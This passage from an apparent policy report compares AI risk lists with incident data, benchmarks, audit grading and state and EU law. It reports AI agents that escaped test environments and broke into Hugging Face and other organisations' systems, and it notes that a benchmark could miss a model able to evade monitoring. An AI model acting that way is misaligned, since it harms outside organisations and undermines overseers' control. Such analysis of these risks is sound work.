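About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate entries. For the comparison, Lambros and Wilson gathered 6,639 incidents, nearly all from public databases of software vulnerabilities and the rest from a database of AI harms. Three language models assigned each incident to an entry or marked it as out of scope. A statistical model adjusted the counts for classification errors, which were large for some entries. For example, only 13% of the incidents filed under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" belonged there.

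They compared the rankings using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a near miss less than a wide one. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from -0.16 to 0.57. The data therefore fit both chance-level agreement and moderate agreement. Five entries differed most:

| Entry | What it covers | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions that hijack a model, for example ones hidden in a web page | 1 | 12 |
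| Persistent memory poisoning | False information planted in what an agent remembers between tasks | 4 | 16 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | Attacks through a common way of connecting models to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | False or misleading output | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | People using AI as a weapon, for example in disinformation | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson have a plausible explanation for each. Developers defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public, but they would still need those defences even if the count fell to zero. Attacks on memory and tools are new. Misinformation ranks high partly because a deepfake video of a politician could fit any of three entries, and the classifier had to pick one.

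The explanations mostly favour the experts, but the two people offering them help to run the experts' list and so have an interest in that conclusion. They concede that misinformation is the entry most likely to move if the incident data improve. OWASP's August 2026 list gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, and misinformation stayed in the bottom half.

The out-of-scope label is more useful than the ranking for finding gaps. The models gave it to 2,394 incidents, or 36%. But it is difficult to recognise that an incident fits nothing on a list. In a human-checked sample, about 38% of incidents belonged to no entry. One classifier in the study never used the label, and a more advanced model caught only about half of these incidents.

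### Why incidents are an imperfect check

An incident database contains only what people noticed and reported. A grandfather who loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam may well tell a newspaper, but a company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the attacker used AI. In a presentation hosted by NIST, the MIT team warns that most harms from AI go unreported.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, shows how uneven the results can be. An earlier version put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, under malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 were fraud or targeted manipulation. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and the initiative reports that the share of fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of that rise is surely real, because deepfakes became cheap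 to make, but journalists also became more interested in them.

Slow harms hardly show up in incident data. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a large multilingual collection of AI incidents from the news. A report counts as an incident only if it has an identifiable actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. This rule is sensible for matching reports of the same event, but a gradual loss of skills across a profession would never meet it. It may also explain why socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the Repository that Rao and colleagues used but only 4% of their incidents.

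Complaints from the public have similar limits. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy from Reddit posts and compares it with MIT's. The Reddit taxonomy has entries for runaway agents and for companies that offer no human to appeal to, but nothing on AI welfare.

The most serious problem with relying on incidents is that the worst harms may not have happened yet. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the 272 experts in the MIT survey gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trends. Incidents can justify adding an entry to a list, but a lack of them is a poor reason to remove one. Nobody has reported a pandemic that AI helped to cause, so a regulator that deleted every entry without incidents would delete the one on biological weapons.

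Classifying incidents is also uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was low (kappa 0.31). Eight language models then did the same task. After the team revised the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. But the team tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates the model's performance.

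### AI agents as a test of timeliness

AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out tasks such as moving money or changing code. They came into wide use quickly, so they are a good test of whether risk lists stay current.

| List | Date | What it has on agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | No entry of its own |
| MIT Repository, version 1 | August 2024 | AI pursuing its own goals; loss of human agency |
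| MIT Repository, version 3 | April 2025 | Adds multi-agent risks |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, without thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Loss of control; a model's access to other systems as a source of risk |
| OWASP Top 10 | August 2026 | "Excessive Agency", carried over from the 2025 list |

Researchers were writing about these risks as early as 2023. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to agents, draws on 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, the oldest from 2023, and on 30 agent incidents reported in 2025 and 2026.

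By the summer of 2026, agent incidents were common enough that the AI Incident Database (2026) gave them their own group in its May to July roundup, covering AI systems that act on accounts, money and infrastructure. In July, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems. MIT's 2024 subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals fits that case reasonably well. NIST's information security entry fits less well because the agents did the hacking themselves, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

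The lists are much weaker on detail. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) criticizes MIT's multi-agent subdomain for covering how agents interact but not how their identities are managed. If a company's agent kept its payroll login after its project ended, and someone used that login to change salaries, a test for collusion between agents would not have revealed the problem.

OWASP's experts anticipated some of the detailed risks. They ranked memory poisoning fourth, but the working group left it and the entry on tool interfaces out of the published ten, though it still tracks both. Agent incidents also proved hard to classify. When Lambros and Wilson applied the 20 candidate entries to 46 agent incidents collected by another OWASP group, they reproduced only 26% of the labels.

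*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a better way to update a list. The researchers tried to fit 8,356 scenarios generated by a language model, 222 workplace incidents and 11 documented agent failures into an existing taxonomy for generative AI. They looked for recurring themes in whatever didn't fit and extended the taxonomy to cover them, ending with 15 categories and 44 subcategories. Because most of the material was invented, the new categories describe plausible risks, and only the incidents are evidence of problems that have occurred.

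### Gaps and deliberate exclusions

A risk missing from a list is a gap if it falls within the list's stated scope, and a deliberate exclusion if the publisher defined the scope to leave it out.

Until April 2025, the MIT Repository had no subdomain for risks that arise between AI systems, although its team had set out to cover AI risks in general. If two rival shops' pricing agents had learned to keep prices high together, a coder would have had to file the case under another subdomain, such as AI pursuing its own goals, even though each agent might have been doing what its owner wanted.

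OWASP deliberately excludes biased hiring tools from its list, which covers weaknesses in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson therefore count incidents involving these tools among the 2,394 that are out of scope. Discrimination by hiring software that isn't built on a language model is a real harm, but adding it would make the list less useful for its purpose.

For an exclusion, a developer can record the publisher's reason and name the other list that covers the risk, as a hiring company would need to do for bias. For a gap, the developer has to write its own entry. The FAA similarly writes special conditions for novel aircraft designs, but it can require manufacturers to comply with them.

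## Turning a list entry into a test result

After filling the gaps in its list, a developer has only the names of risks. Getting from a name to a verdict takes several decisions, usually made by different people. The table follows one risk, leaks of personal data, through the chain of decisions that Galdon Clavell and colleagues use at Eticas. The last row is an addition to their chain, which ends at the grade.

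| Step | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Leaks of personal data | Eticas, as publisher of the list |
| Mechanism (a way the risk comes about) | Data that one person gave the model comes out to someone else | Eticas |
| Test | Ask the model for email addresses under three conditions | Eticas designs it, and the auditor chooses the scope and runs it |
| Measured value | The model gave the address in 51% of trials | The auditor, using Eticas's formula |
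| Severity band | 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | Eticas, before the audit |
| Grade | E on a scale from A to E | Eticas's grading rule |
| Acceptance criterion | None | A regulator, a client or the developer, if anyone |

Eticas has already set the bands and the grading rule, and someone outside the audit has to decide which grade is good enough, so the auditor controls only the steps in between.

### How finely to divide the list

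The number of entries affects everything that follows. A leaked home address belongs somewhere different in each of these lists:

| Entries | List | Where the leaked address belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Specified risks in the EU Code | Nowhere, unless the provider adds a privacy risk of its own |
| 12 | NIST AI 600-1 | Data privacy, together with unauthorised use of data |
| 24 | MIT subdomains | The subdomain on privacy leaks |
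| 70 | Eticas | Sensitive information leakage, together with leaked business secrets |
| 314 | AIR 2024 | One or more of its 72 privacy entries |
| 1,725 | Risks in the MIT Repository | Dozens of entries from different documents |

If an entry is too broad, a model can both pass and fail it. A chatbot might never reveal an address even though its developer trained it on medical records without permission, and both fall under NIST's data privacy risk. Very narrow entries create extra work. A developer could test most of AIR 2024's 72 privacy entries with one script, changing only the type of data, but would still have to file 72 results.

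Eticas's rule is to split and merge entries until each one has a single test method. Splitting helps with bias because different forms of it need different tests. An auditor can find a hiring model's preference for French names by comparing outcomes, but has to read a story generator's output to notice that every nurse is a woman. If a lending model gets more skewed as it learns from its own decisions, only monitoring over time will reveal it. Eticas merged leaks of business secrets with leaks of personal data, presumably because similar tests reveal both.

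The rule gives 70 entries, of which a full audit typically covers 10 to 30. This is a sensible size, and the rule is better than picking a round number. But it ties the list to current test methods, so the list has to change as they do. Eticas has already retired 25 entries at this level. Eticas also doesn't quite follow its own rule, because its entry on leaks covers four mechanisms, two of which it tests with different procedures and severity bands. The unit of testing is therefore the mechanism, and a compliance file organised only by entry would be too coarse even with Eticas's list.

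### One entry from start to finish

For the entry on personal data, Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish every step from list entry to test result. They took their measurements from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a public benchmark, rather than from an audit of a live product. The model tested was GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version that newer models have long since surpassed.

The test covers disclosure, in which personal data enters the text the model is working with and the model later reveals it. The data were email addresses. In one condition, the model was only asked for the address. In the other two, the prompt also contained examples of a model handing over personal data, one example in one condition and three in the other, which put pressure on the model to do the same.

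| Condition | Trials in which the model disclosed the address | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

An entry's grade depends on its highest severity, which is 5 here, so the grade is E. Eticas also flags the pattern of results, in this case as "SYSTEMIC" because two of the three results have a severity of 3 or more.

Averaging the three rates instead of applying the peak rule would have hidden the worst result, because the average is 45% and severity 5 begins at 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the useful finding is the pattern across the three rates, because the model protected the address from a lazy attacker but disclosed it under light pressure.

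But under a peak rule, the hardest test anyone runs determines the grade. An auditor who stopped at the first condition would have recorded a severity of 1. *DecodingTrust* also reports that GPT-4 protected every type of personal data when the examples in the prompt showed a model refusing. So two auditors can give the same model very different grades on the same entry unless the list's publisher also fixes the test conditions, as the FAA does with the dim lights and blocked exits.

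The bands matter just as much. Severity 5 begins at 30% for memorisation, where a model reveals personal data from its training text, but at 60% for disclosure. Eticas is stricter on memorisation because people may not know that the model has their data, whereas a user who types in an address does. This is a reasonable judgement, and Eticas describes the published bands as a first-pass calibration that it will refine. If it moved the start of severity 5 for disclosure from 60% to 90%, the same measurements would peak at severity 4 and presumably get a better grade.

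Outsiders can dispute the 60% figure because Eticas published it. Eticas has not published most of its bands, and those could not serve as requirements because a developer would not know what it had to achieve.

Eticas is more open about what it has not tested. Its entry on leaks lists two further mechanisms, data passing between customers of the same system and extraction of a system's hidden instructions, and marks both as having no test yet. These marks work like the empty cells in the FAA's compliance table. They matter most for good grades, because one bad result is enough to justify an E, but an A based on two of the four mechanisms would give no information about the other two.

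### A benchmark built from 314 entries

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test models against every entry of a taxonomy. It started from the 314 entries of AIR 2024 because existing benchmarks covered them unevenly. Of the taxonomy's 45 broader categories, HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32, and none of the three covered automated decision-making.

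The team worked in four steps:

1. Language models drafted five to ten prompts for each entry, and people edited them over two or three rounds. One prompt for the entry on creditworthiness describes a fictional bank customer with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000, and asks the model to decide on a $50,000 loan.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in uncommon dialects, and again with an appeal to some authority, and people checked the results. The finished set has 5,694 prompts.
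3. GPT-4o scored each answer, using instructions specific to the entry. Help with the risky request scored 0, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a refusal 1.
4. The team calculated each model's refusal rate, which is the share of answers that scored 1.

GPT-4o's scores agreed well with human scores (kappa 0.86). Kappa was 0.69 in an earlier benchmark that used the same scoring instructions for every category, so writing separate instructions for each entry seems to have improved agreement.

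Average refusal rates across 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for the Anthropic Claude 3 model that refused most often. Testing narrow entries revealed differences that broad ones would have hidden. For example, nearly all the models refused to write hate speech about age, but many were much more willing to write it about gender, occupation or genetic information. Anthropic's usage policy covered advice in regulated industries such as law and medicine, yet its models refused fewer than 20% of requests for such advice.

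Because the prompts are spread across 314 entries, each entry has only about 18. By a common rule of thumb, an assessor who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A model that refused all 18 prompts for an entry could therefore still comply with roughly one in six requests of that kind. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the prompts are rewordings of each other.

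Refusal is also a poor measure of legal compliance. Zeng and colleagues tested the models on the 11 categories they matched to the EU AI Act's high-risk and prohibited uses. The Claude 3 models refused about 71% of these requests on average, and the team concluded that no model's refusals fully aligned with the Act. But the Act allows credit scoring under its high-risk rules, and a bank could not use a model that refused to assess loan applications. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything may not be ideal, and that a real system may have human checks that their benchmark leaves out.

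Stanford's HELM project hosts a public leaderboard for AIR-Bench. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the benchmark a "genuine and unusual step toward measurement", but object that it tests models and not the wider systems that regulators audit. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, used its results to show that a refusal rate is a poor measure of exposure to harm. They multiplied the share of requests that one model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not refuse by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

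| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to its inputs. The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content don't match this calculation, apparently because the two rows were mixed up, but its conclusion still holds. The refusal rates are all above 80%, while exposure differs by a factor of about 800.

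Even the corrected figures leave out severity. A single answer that helps someone harm themselves may be worse than 900 explicit stories. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. An auditor who wants severity bands will usually have to write them, as Eticas did.

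### What popular benchmarks leave untested

AIR-Bench started with a taxonomy and wrote questions for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) instead sorted 194,955 existing questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the EU Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The paper's list has 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code, so it probably follows a draft.

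A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions, and one question could count towards several categories. The researchers first compared its sorting with that of human experts on 597 questions and got a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The paper gives the number of questions in each category and the category's average share of the questions in six benchmarks. The average weights each benchmark equally, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as the 115,700 in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This weighting changes the percentages a good deal. The figures below come from the August 2025 version of the paper, and the third column is calculated from its counts.

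| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
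| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Autonomous AI research and development | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The three zeros are the most important result, and no method of averaging changes them. All three are central to loss of control, which every signatory of the Code must assess. The large numbers are less reliable. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the researchers count a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination, although misremembering the boiling point of ethanol is different from inventing a court case.

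The researchers also grouped the categories under the Code's four specified risks, and their choice of grouping strongly affects the measured coverage. They found that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these are about hallucination or bias. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategic, so a wrong answer to an exam question doesn't qualify. If only the questions about manipulating, persuading or deceiving counted, the coverage would fall to 0.3%.

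*Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that developers can't meet the Code with the benchmarks they most often publicise, but weaker evidence that nobody tests for the missing risks. It covers six benchmarks chosen by the researchers and excludes confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR. It also excludes SecureBio's tests, which its own survey lists among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the count of 17 CBRN questions partly reflects the choice of benchmarks.

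More relevant tests have appeared since. EU-Agent-Bench, from late 2025, checks whether AI agents break EU legal norms in generated scenarios. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a leaderboard ranking how well safeguards resist attack, along with a minimal standard. The standard is closer to a pass mark than anything in most public benchmarks. OpenAI's decoy test of GPT-6 Astra is also relevant to loss of control, though OpenAI ran it on its own models.

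### How the mapping and the scoring rule decide a grade

The Systemic Risk Index is the most complete public attempt to test models against the EU list. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They used the MIT Repository to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to one of the four risks.

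Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the team scores only altered versions of the original questions. Some reword a request, change its level of formality or turn it into a how-to question, and one asks the model to reconsider its answer. Another hides the request in a realistic work situation, with documents and a conversation history. A human checker compared 96 altered requests with the originals and found that 83% still involved the same harm. For harmful manipulation only 67% did, so those scores are less reliable.

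Two language models graded the answers that had no fixed key. They agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappas of 0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82 between the humans). One model is from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores. The human check covered fewer than 100 answers, too few to rule out a small bias.

The dashboard shows each score as an average, which counts the altered versions together, and as a worst case, which takes only the lowest score for each item. All 18 models scored lower on the worst case, by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

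| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Gemma and Llama comply about equally often on average, but Llama complies with at least one version of a request much more often. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep rewording a question until it works, so the worst case is a better guide to misuse risk than the average.

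The size of the fall also depends on how many versions the team wrote. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to any version, independently of the others. Its average score is 90. With five versions, its worst-case score is 59, because it has a 59% chance of answering all five safely. With ten versions, the same model scores 35, so a worst-case score can't be interpreted without knowing the number of versions.

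The choice of benchmarks can change a grade just as much. Emmerson and colleagues mark some benchmarks as "diagnostic" and leave them out of the scores. The table shows two of Anthropic's worst-case grades recalculated from the published scores with different choices of benchmarks.

| Risk | Benchmarks counted | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | As published: two sets of harmful requests | 85.7 | A- |
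| CBRN | The same two, plus a test of weapons knowledge marked as diagnostic | 59.8 | C+ |
| Harmful manipulation | As published: 11 benchmarks | 59.8 | C+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Only the benchmark that casts the model as an unethical persuader | 84.9 | A- |

Two defensible changes to the mapping swap the grades. Leaving out the weapons knowledge test makes practical sense, because every company scores below 10 on it and it hardly separates them. But without it, the published CBRN grade measures only whether a model refuses, which is a propensity, while the Code's entry is mainly about what a model enables people to do. In the other row, some of the 11 manipulation benchmarks are far from the Code's definition, such as one that tests whether a model notices that a famous quotation has the wrong author.

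Emmerson and colleagues partly deal with capability through a slider on the dashboard. It combines the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c* from an outside index, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, and a weak model has 70 and 20. With *w* at 0, the strong model leads by 85 to 70. With *w* at 0.5, the strong model scores √(85 × 40), or 58, and the weak model scores √(70 × 80), or 75. The slider makes the assumption visible, which is an improvement on a leaderboard with a single ranking. But it can't make up for missing evidence about weapons, because general capability includes skills like writing good essays.

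The grade for loss of control rests on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. A model that had learned to give modest answers would score well, whether or not it could evade its developer's monitoring. The gap Prandi and colleagues found therefore remains even in an index built around the EU list. The index also omits GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rated Critical, so its B for OpenAI's models on cyber offence is already out of date.

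Emmerson and colleagues say they don't treat their mapping as definitive and that the dashboard does not certify anyone as safe or compliant. Readers may miss these caveats. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

### From a score to evidence of compliance

A B+ on the dashboard, an E from Eticas or 89% on AIR-Bench doesn't show whether a model meets the Code, because the Code has no rule that such a grade or score would satisfy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that such tests measure what a model can do or tends to do, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is.

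Older industries write the criterion in terms of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

A criterion also determines how much testing is enough. If the limit were one leaked address in 10,000 attempts, then by the same rule of thumb a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that its model met the limit. The trials would also have to resemble the ways people use and attack the product. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per entry, and the Systemic Risk Index has 1,188 items for all four risks. Their designers had no particular limit to demonstrate, so they had no reason to collect more.

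The best reply is that public benchmarks don't need their own acceptance criteria, because developers supply them through their capability thresholds and safety cases. A safety case connects the threshold to the test. It might argue that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen because it scored 20% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and biologists judge that a model would have to score at least 60% for anyone to rely on it. The 60% criterion comes from the safety case, so the benchmark only has to provide the model's score.

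This reply works in principle. Unlike a benchmark score alone, a safety case can also combine several weak tests, explain why they are relevant and allow for their errors. Safety cases suit weapons and hacking risks better than discrimination, which depends much less on capability.

The criteria developers supply are uneven. Ziosi and colleagues find that some companies stop work when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards. Companies often leave out the safety margin the Code requires, so a score just under the limit passes even if testers didn't draw out everything the model could do.

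There is also no agreed way to combine the results for different risks. Eticas grades an entry by its worst result. The Systemic Risk Index averages the four risks, so a good score on weapons can offset a poor one on manipulation. In aviation, a manufacturer can't offset a failed evacuation test with excellent brakes. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. The Code is closer to aviation because a provider has to justify accepting each risk, so a safety case that followed the Code would need a separate criterion for each one.

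A developer could make its criteria much more convincing by publishing, before it runs a test, the score that would change its mind. OpenAI already chooses indicative scores in advance, but they don't bind its advisory group. If a model exceeded a published score and the company went ahead anyway, it would at least have to explain publicly why.

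## Checking a list's legal standing and revisions

A developer that ignores its own published pass mark may have to explain itself, but whether anyone can impose a stronger sanction than embarrassment depends on the list. Nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the MIT Repository. The EU has a regulator for its four risks, at least one state's law gives legal weight to NIST's twelve, and a California law can bind a company to a list the company wrote itself. Publishers also revise their lists, so an assessor needs to know which version a law refers to and how a revision affects evidence already on file.

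### What signing the EU Code does

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not list the risks. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet these requirements. According to the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code is a "guiding document" and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

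A signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the Code and still break the law. A formal European standard would protect it better, because under Article 55 a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Signing still has practical value, because the AI Office can check a signatory against commitments it already knows, and the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

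Companies can sign the Code's chapters separately. In the Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the risk list, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta had refused to sign.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has. Under Article 55, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It does not have to use the Code's four headings, but it would be unwise to ignore them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. It could easily have to explain, for example, why it had not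 tested for harmful manipulation.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information, even if the model complies with the rules.

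### The Anthropic and OpenAI cases

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

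The cases concern AI agents that got out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's model reached three organisations' systems because a testing partner had mistakenly given it real internet access. KultureGeek reports that the model used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how each company has changed its risk assessments since.

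Both companies have signed the Code, and its entries on loss of control and cyber offence describe these events reasonably well. Whether the Act applied at all is a harder legal question, because the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

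Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the duties began at release. The companies can answer that the article binds providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. The Commission's position seems more workable for agents that attack outsiders, but no court has tested it. A developer who starts collecting evidence on release day would have none about an escape during testing.

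### NIST's revision

NIST has no comparable powers, and companies use its framework voluntarily. NIST is also rewriting the framework. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) web page, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The instruction names the 2023 framework and not AI 600-1, but NIST would probably want the two to be consistent. Three of AI 600-1's twelve risks look exposed:

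| Reference to remove | Most exposed risk in AI 600-1 | Likely effect of deleting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information integrity | Large, because NIST tags more than 70 of its 212 actions with it |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful bias and homogenization | Large for hiring and lending tools, whose developers would lose a heading for unequal treatment |
| Climate change | Environmental impacts | Small, because only four actions have the tag |

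NIST could remove the words without removing the risks. A test for fake audio of a candidate would be just as useful if the risk were renamed "content authenticity", and a hiring tool that rejects applicants for their race breaks civil rights law whatever NIST calls the problem. But if NIST deleted information integrity, its list would probably lose the MIT subdomain on disinformation, one of the two subdomains it shares with the EU's four risks, which would reduce the containment of the EU list in NIST's from 0.40 to 0.20.

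NIST says it is revising the framework, but no new text had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it has kept publishing documents to supplement the existing version. In April it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The practices address much the same problem as the Hugging Face incident, which fits poorly under any of the twelve risks in AI 600-1, so a company that follows only that document would miss them.

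### Texas and Colorado

A voluntary list can acquire legal force when a legislature refers to it. The Texas Legislature did this in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since 1 January 2026. The chapter prohibits a few uses of AI, including those intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces it, but must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Each violation that cannot be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

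Suppose a manager at a staffing agency sets up a screening tool to reject everyone over 50. The agency has a defence if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes there is a violation
- through testing, including red-teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review process, if it also "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework

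Following NIST is not a defence without the discovery, and it matters only when the discovery comes from an internal review. If a rejected applicant complained, or a red team noticed that nobody over 50 got an interview, the agency would not need the profile. The description of this as a safe harbour for following NIST, which people sometimes use, is therefore an overstatement.

The chapter does not define substantial compliance. The 212 actions suggested in AI 600-1 are optional, so a court would have to decide how many are enough. The paired-CV test would not settle a Texas case either, because the Texas Legislature specified that an unequal effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate.

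Colorado went further than Texas with its 2024 AI Act, but has since repealed and replaced it. The Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Dhiman notes that the Act also recognised the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove.

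Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law drops the risk management and impact assessment duties. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

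The replacement also removes the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* considers this less significant than it appears. There is little left to defend against once the duty of care has gone. A company that organised its evidence by NIST's functions to satisfy Colorado can still use some of it, because developers must give their customers documentation of known limitations, risks and harmful uses. But the NIST headings no longer have legal value there.

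### Catastrophic harm in state law

Two states have written their own short risk lists. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something on the law's list.

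New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That text used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June definition is a poor guide to the final one. It still makes a useful comparison:

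| EU specified risk | California's SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Creation or use of a weapon |
| Cyber offence | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight | Only if the model commits a crime without meaningful human intervention |
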